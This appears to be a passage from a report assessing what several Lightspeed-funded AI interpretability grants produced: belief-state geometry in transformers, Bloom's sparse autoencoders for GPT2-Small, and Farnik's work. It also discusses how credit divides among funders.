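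Two belief states can give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the digit after that. After 0 and then 1, the next digit is random, with even odds, and the one after it is always 0. After 1 and then 0, the odds for the next digit are also even, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that stored only the next-digit odds would make worse predictions one step later. Shai and the others therefore expected a network to store the full belief state, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

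To test this, they used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each belief state assigns a probability to each of the three hidden states, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For Mess3, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They trained a small four-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on strings from Mess3. They then used ordinary linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the transformer's activations, the 64 numbers it computes at each position in its final layer. The predictions formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

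Because a regression with 64 input variables can produce patterns that aren't there, the researchers ran several checks. The fractal was missing early in training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues expanded the post into a paper of the same title for NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They added a source that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. The source has 36 belief states, many of which give identical odds for the next token. The expected geometry did not appear in any one layer of the network, but it did appear when they combined all the layers. Distances between points in the network closely matched distances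 between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). This is better evidence for the theory than the fractal, because in Mess3 the belief states and the next-token odds have much the same geometry.

The sources in these experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. The paper also left open whether a network uses the belief state to make its predictions. The theory doesn't require the linear layout that the regression found. At a hackathon, Rick Goldstein had set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the two-random-bits source perfectly without such a layout.

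### What came of Shai's project

Shai and Paul Riechers, a physicist and co-author who had turned down a tenure-track job, founded the research organisation Simplex to continue the work. In their funding application on Manifund, they reported seed money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Shai added in a comment that SFF grantors had committed $30,000. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) reports that Simplex also had a grant from the Astera Institute by August 2025. Astera lists Shai as Simplex's co-lead.

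Daniel Filan, another Lightspeed recipient, interviewed Shai and Riechers for the podcast AXRP in September 2024. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists him as their co-author on a 2025 paper about how a transformer's design constrains its belief updates. No evidence links the Lightspeed money for Filan's podcast to this episode.

The most important follow-up was *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (September 2026), by Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai. They looked for belief states in six openly available language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They put 20,000 letters from an artificial source into the prompt and left the model to infer the pattern as it processed them, without training it on the source. They used 40 sources and designed 30 of them themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen those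 30 before.

In the last quarter of each prompt, a linear regression on the best layer's activations recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. The team then altered the part of the activations the regression had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the altered activations still matched the right belief state, and got much worse when the team substituted an unrelated one. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the models use the information.

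The team chose sources that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often belief states appear in general. The models' predictions were also less accurate than the regression suggests. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, and the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, sometimes did no better than one that uses only the last letter. The team's explanation is that the models hold more information than reaches their output.

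The hope for AI safety is that a theory of what a model must represent will help people understand and monitor it. These experiments used strings of two or three letters, so they are far from detecting a dangerous plan in ordinary text. Even so, the project, which began on a $75,500 award, has led to more than most small grants do: an organisation, two main-conference papers by 2025 and a test on real language models.

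### Bloom's change of direction

Bloom's $52,000 award was for a "Trajectory Models Study", but some of the money went to different and more successful work.

A trajectory model learns from recordings of an agent's observations, actions and rewards, and predicts what the agent will do next. Bloom hoped that studying small trajectory models would show how networks represent goals. The research began before the Lightspeed grant. According to *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, it started as Bloom's final project at ARENA, a training course in alignment engineering. It then continued on a grant through Manifund.

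Bloom's progress report on Manifund includes several negative results. Bloom and Jay Bailey then found and manipulated some of the internal representations of a model that navigates a simple grid, and described the work in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. With Matthew Watkins, Bloom later studied how the language model GPT-J represents the spelling of words, given that it receives whole tokens instead of letters. They found directions in its activations that correspond to letters, but this didn't tell them what would happen if they deleted a letter from a token's representation. When they did, the model tended to predict a later letter from the same word.

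Bloom wrote that the work had gone more slowly than expected and that it would be hard to claim it had "moved the needle" on alignment. The project was a bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. Bloom switched to sparse autoencoders after checking with the two main Manifund funders and with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Bloom's report doesn't mention checking with Lightspeed.

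It mentions that the Lightspeed grant would pay for another six months. If the whole $52,000 was for those six months, the award paid at a rate of $104,000 a year, possibly including computing costs. There is little other evidence of how long Lightspeed awards lasted.

A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network meant to make a language model readable. It takes the activations from one point in the model and rebuilds them from a large dictionary of "features", using as few as possible each time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. One of Bloom's features responds to presidents, for example, and another to thanks and apologies.

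Bloom's main release was *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. It contains 12 autoencoders, one for each layer of GPT2-Small, a language model that researchers often study. Each autoencoder has about 25,000 features, of which an average of 12 to 71 are active per token, depending on the layer.

The usual test is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much its predictions worsen. The original model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.3, and the reconstructions raised it to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. At the worst layer, the model gives the correct next token roughly a quarter less probability, so the autoencoder still misses information that matters for prediction.

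The release also made this kind of research cheaper. Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an autoencoder with 50,000 features. These smaller ones took about three hours each and gave similar results on the main measures. In the progress report, Bloom had budgeted for 12 hours of computing per autoencoder at $3 an hour, or about $430 for a set of 12. At three hours each, the same set would cost $108.

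Bloom at first gave much of the credit to "ghost gradients", a technique from Anthropic that revives dead features, which no longer respond to any input. Because Bloom had published the code with the results, a reader was able to find a mistake in it within a day. Bloom ran further tests and reported that the technique hadn't been working as intended. The autoencoders were still good, and the later layers had few dead features mainly because the dictionaries were smaller.

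Others kept using Bloom's tools. In a later funding proposal, McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher, described Bloom as the owner of SAELens and a contributor to Neuronpedia. SAELens is a library for training sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse features, and it still hosts the GPT-2 autoencoders in 2026.

ML Anthology lists eight publications by Joseph Isaac Bloom, including a NeurIPS 2025 paper on "feature absorption". In feature absorption, a feature that seems to track something general, such as words starting with a certain letter, fails to respond to some examples because a more specific feature responds to them instead. The problem bears directly on a question in Bloom's Manifund report: whether sparse autoencoders systematically misrepresent what a model has learned.

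### Farnik and the missing link

A plausible match between a grant and a researcher's work can easily be wrong, as Lucy Farnik's case shows. She is an interpretability researcher with an uncommon surname, so the $60,000 for "Farnik Interpretability" was very probably hers. But in her online CV, she describes the Bristol AI Safety Centre, a small lab she co-founded and co-led from August 2023 to January 2024, as "funded by Lightspeed Grants" and focused on AI security.

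The Survival and Flourishing Fund table separately lists $15,800 for "BAISC", which looks like an abbreviation of the centre's name. If so, the CV refers to that award, and no public statement explains what the $60,000 paid for. Alternatively, both awards may have supported the centre.

Farnik was new to the field when she applied. According to her profile at the University of Bristol, where she studied computer science, she started AI research at the end of January 2023, about five months before the Lightspeed deadline. By the deadline, she had already co-written a paper on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. She began a PhD at Bristol in September 2023 and joined the MATS mentoring programme in November. For about three months, she was a PhD student, a MATS scholar and the co-leader of a lab at the same time.

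At MATS, Farnik worked with Nanda on tracing how features in one layer of a model affect features in another. She described this work in a report on a separate Manifund grant for a PhD salary. Her best-known paper on a similar subject is *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Ordinary sparse autoencoders represent the activations at each point in a model with few features, but each feature may still depend on many features at the previous point. The paper's method also pushes the network towards having few of these connections, so that a person has fewer to trace.

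This paper is hard to attribute to the $60,000, because it came out more than a year after the centre's listed end date, and Farnik's PhD, MATS and the Manifund grant all have a stronger visible connection to its subject. She has since moved on to studying the robustness of AI agents and how they can keep learning, still as a PhD student at Bristol.

### Who gets the credit

MATS lists the paper by Shai and colleagues as the output of its fellow Riechers, who was in the programme for part of the project. PIBBSS and Lightspeed could reasonably list it too, so someone adding up the three funders' achievements would count the same paper three times.

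Even the funding is hard to separate, because Tallinn also funded the $186,000 that SFF recommended for PIBBSS in the same round. His money may therefore have reached Shai's project both directly and through PIBBSS.

Bloom's autoencoders also had many backers. Bloom credited Manifund's donors alongside Lightspeed, had Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors at MATS, and relied on training advice published by Anthropic. Bloom turned down funding from MATS, so the Lightspeed and Manifund grants probably covered most of Bloom's living costs. Without them, Bloom might have accepted the MATS money and done much the same work.

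Shai's grant is more likely to have made a difference, because it came first. Shai was changing fields and probably had few results in AI to show another funder. By the time PIBBSS and Astera became involved, there was more to judge. But Shai hasn't said what would have happened without Lightspeed and, as a Stanford neuroscientist, may have had other ways to pay for a few months of research.

MATS was involved with all three researchers, directly for Bloom and Farnik and through Riechers for Shai. They received money as individuals but didn't work alone for long. Their results are therefore evidence for giving promising people money early and letting them change plans, but much weaker evidence that people do good alignment research without colleagues or mentors.
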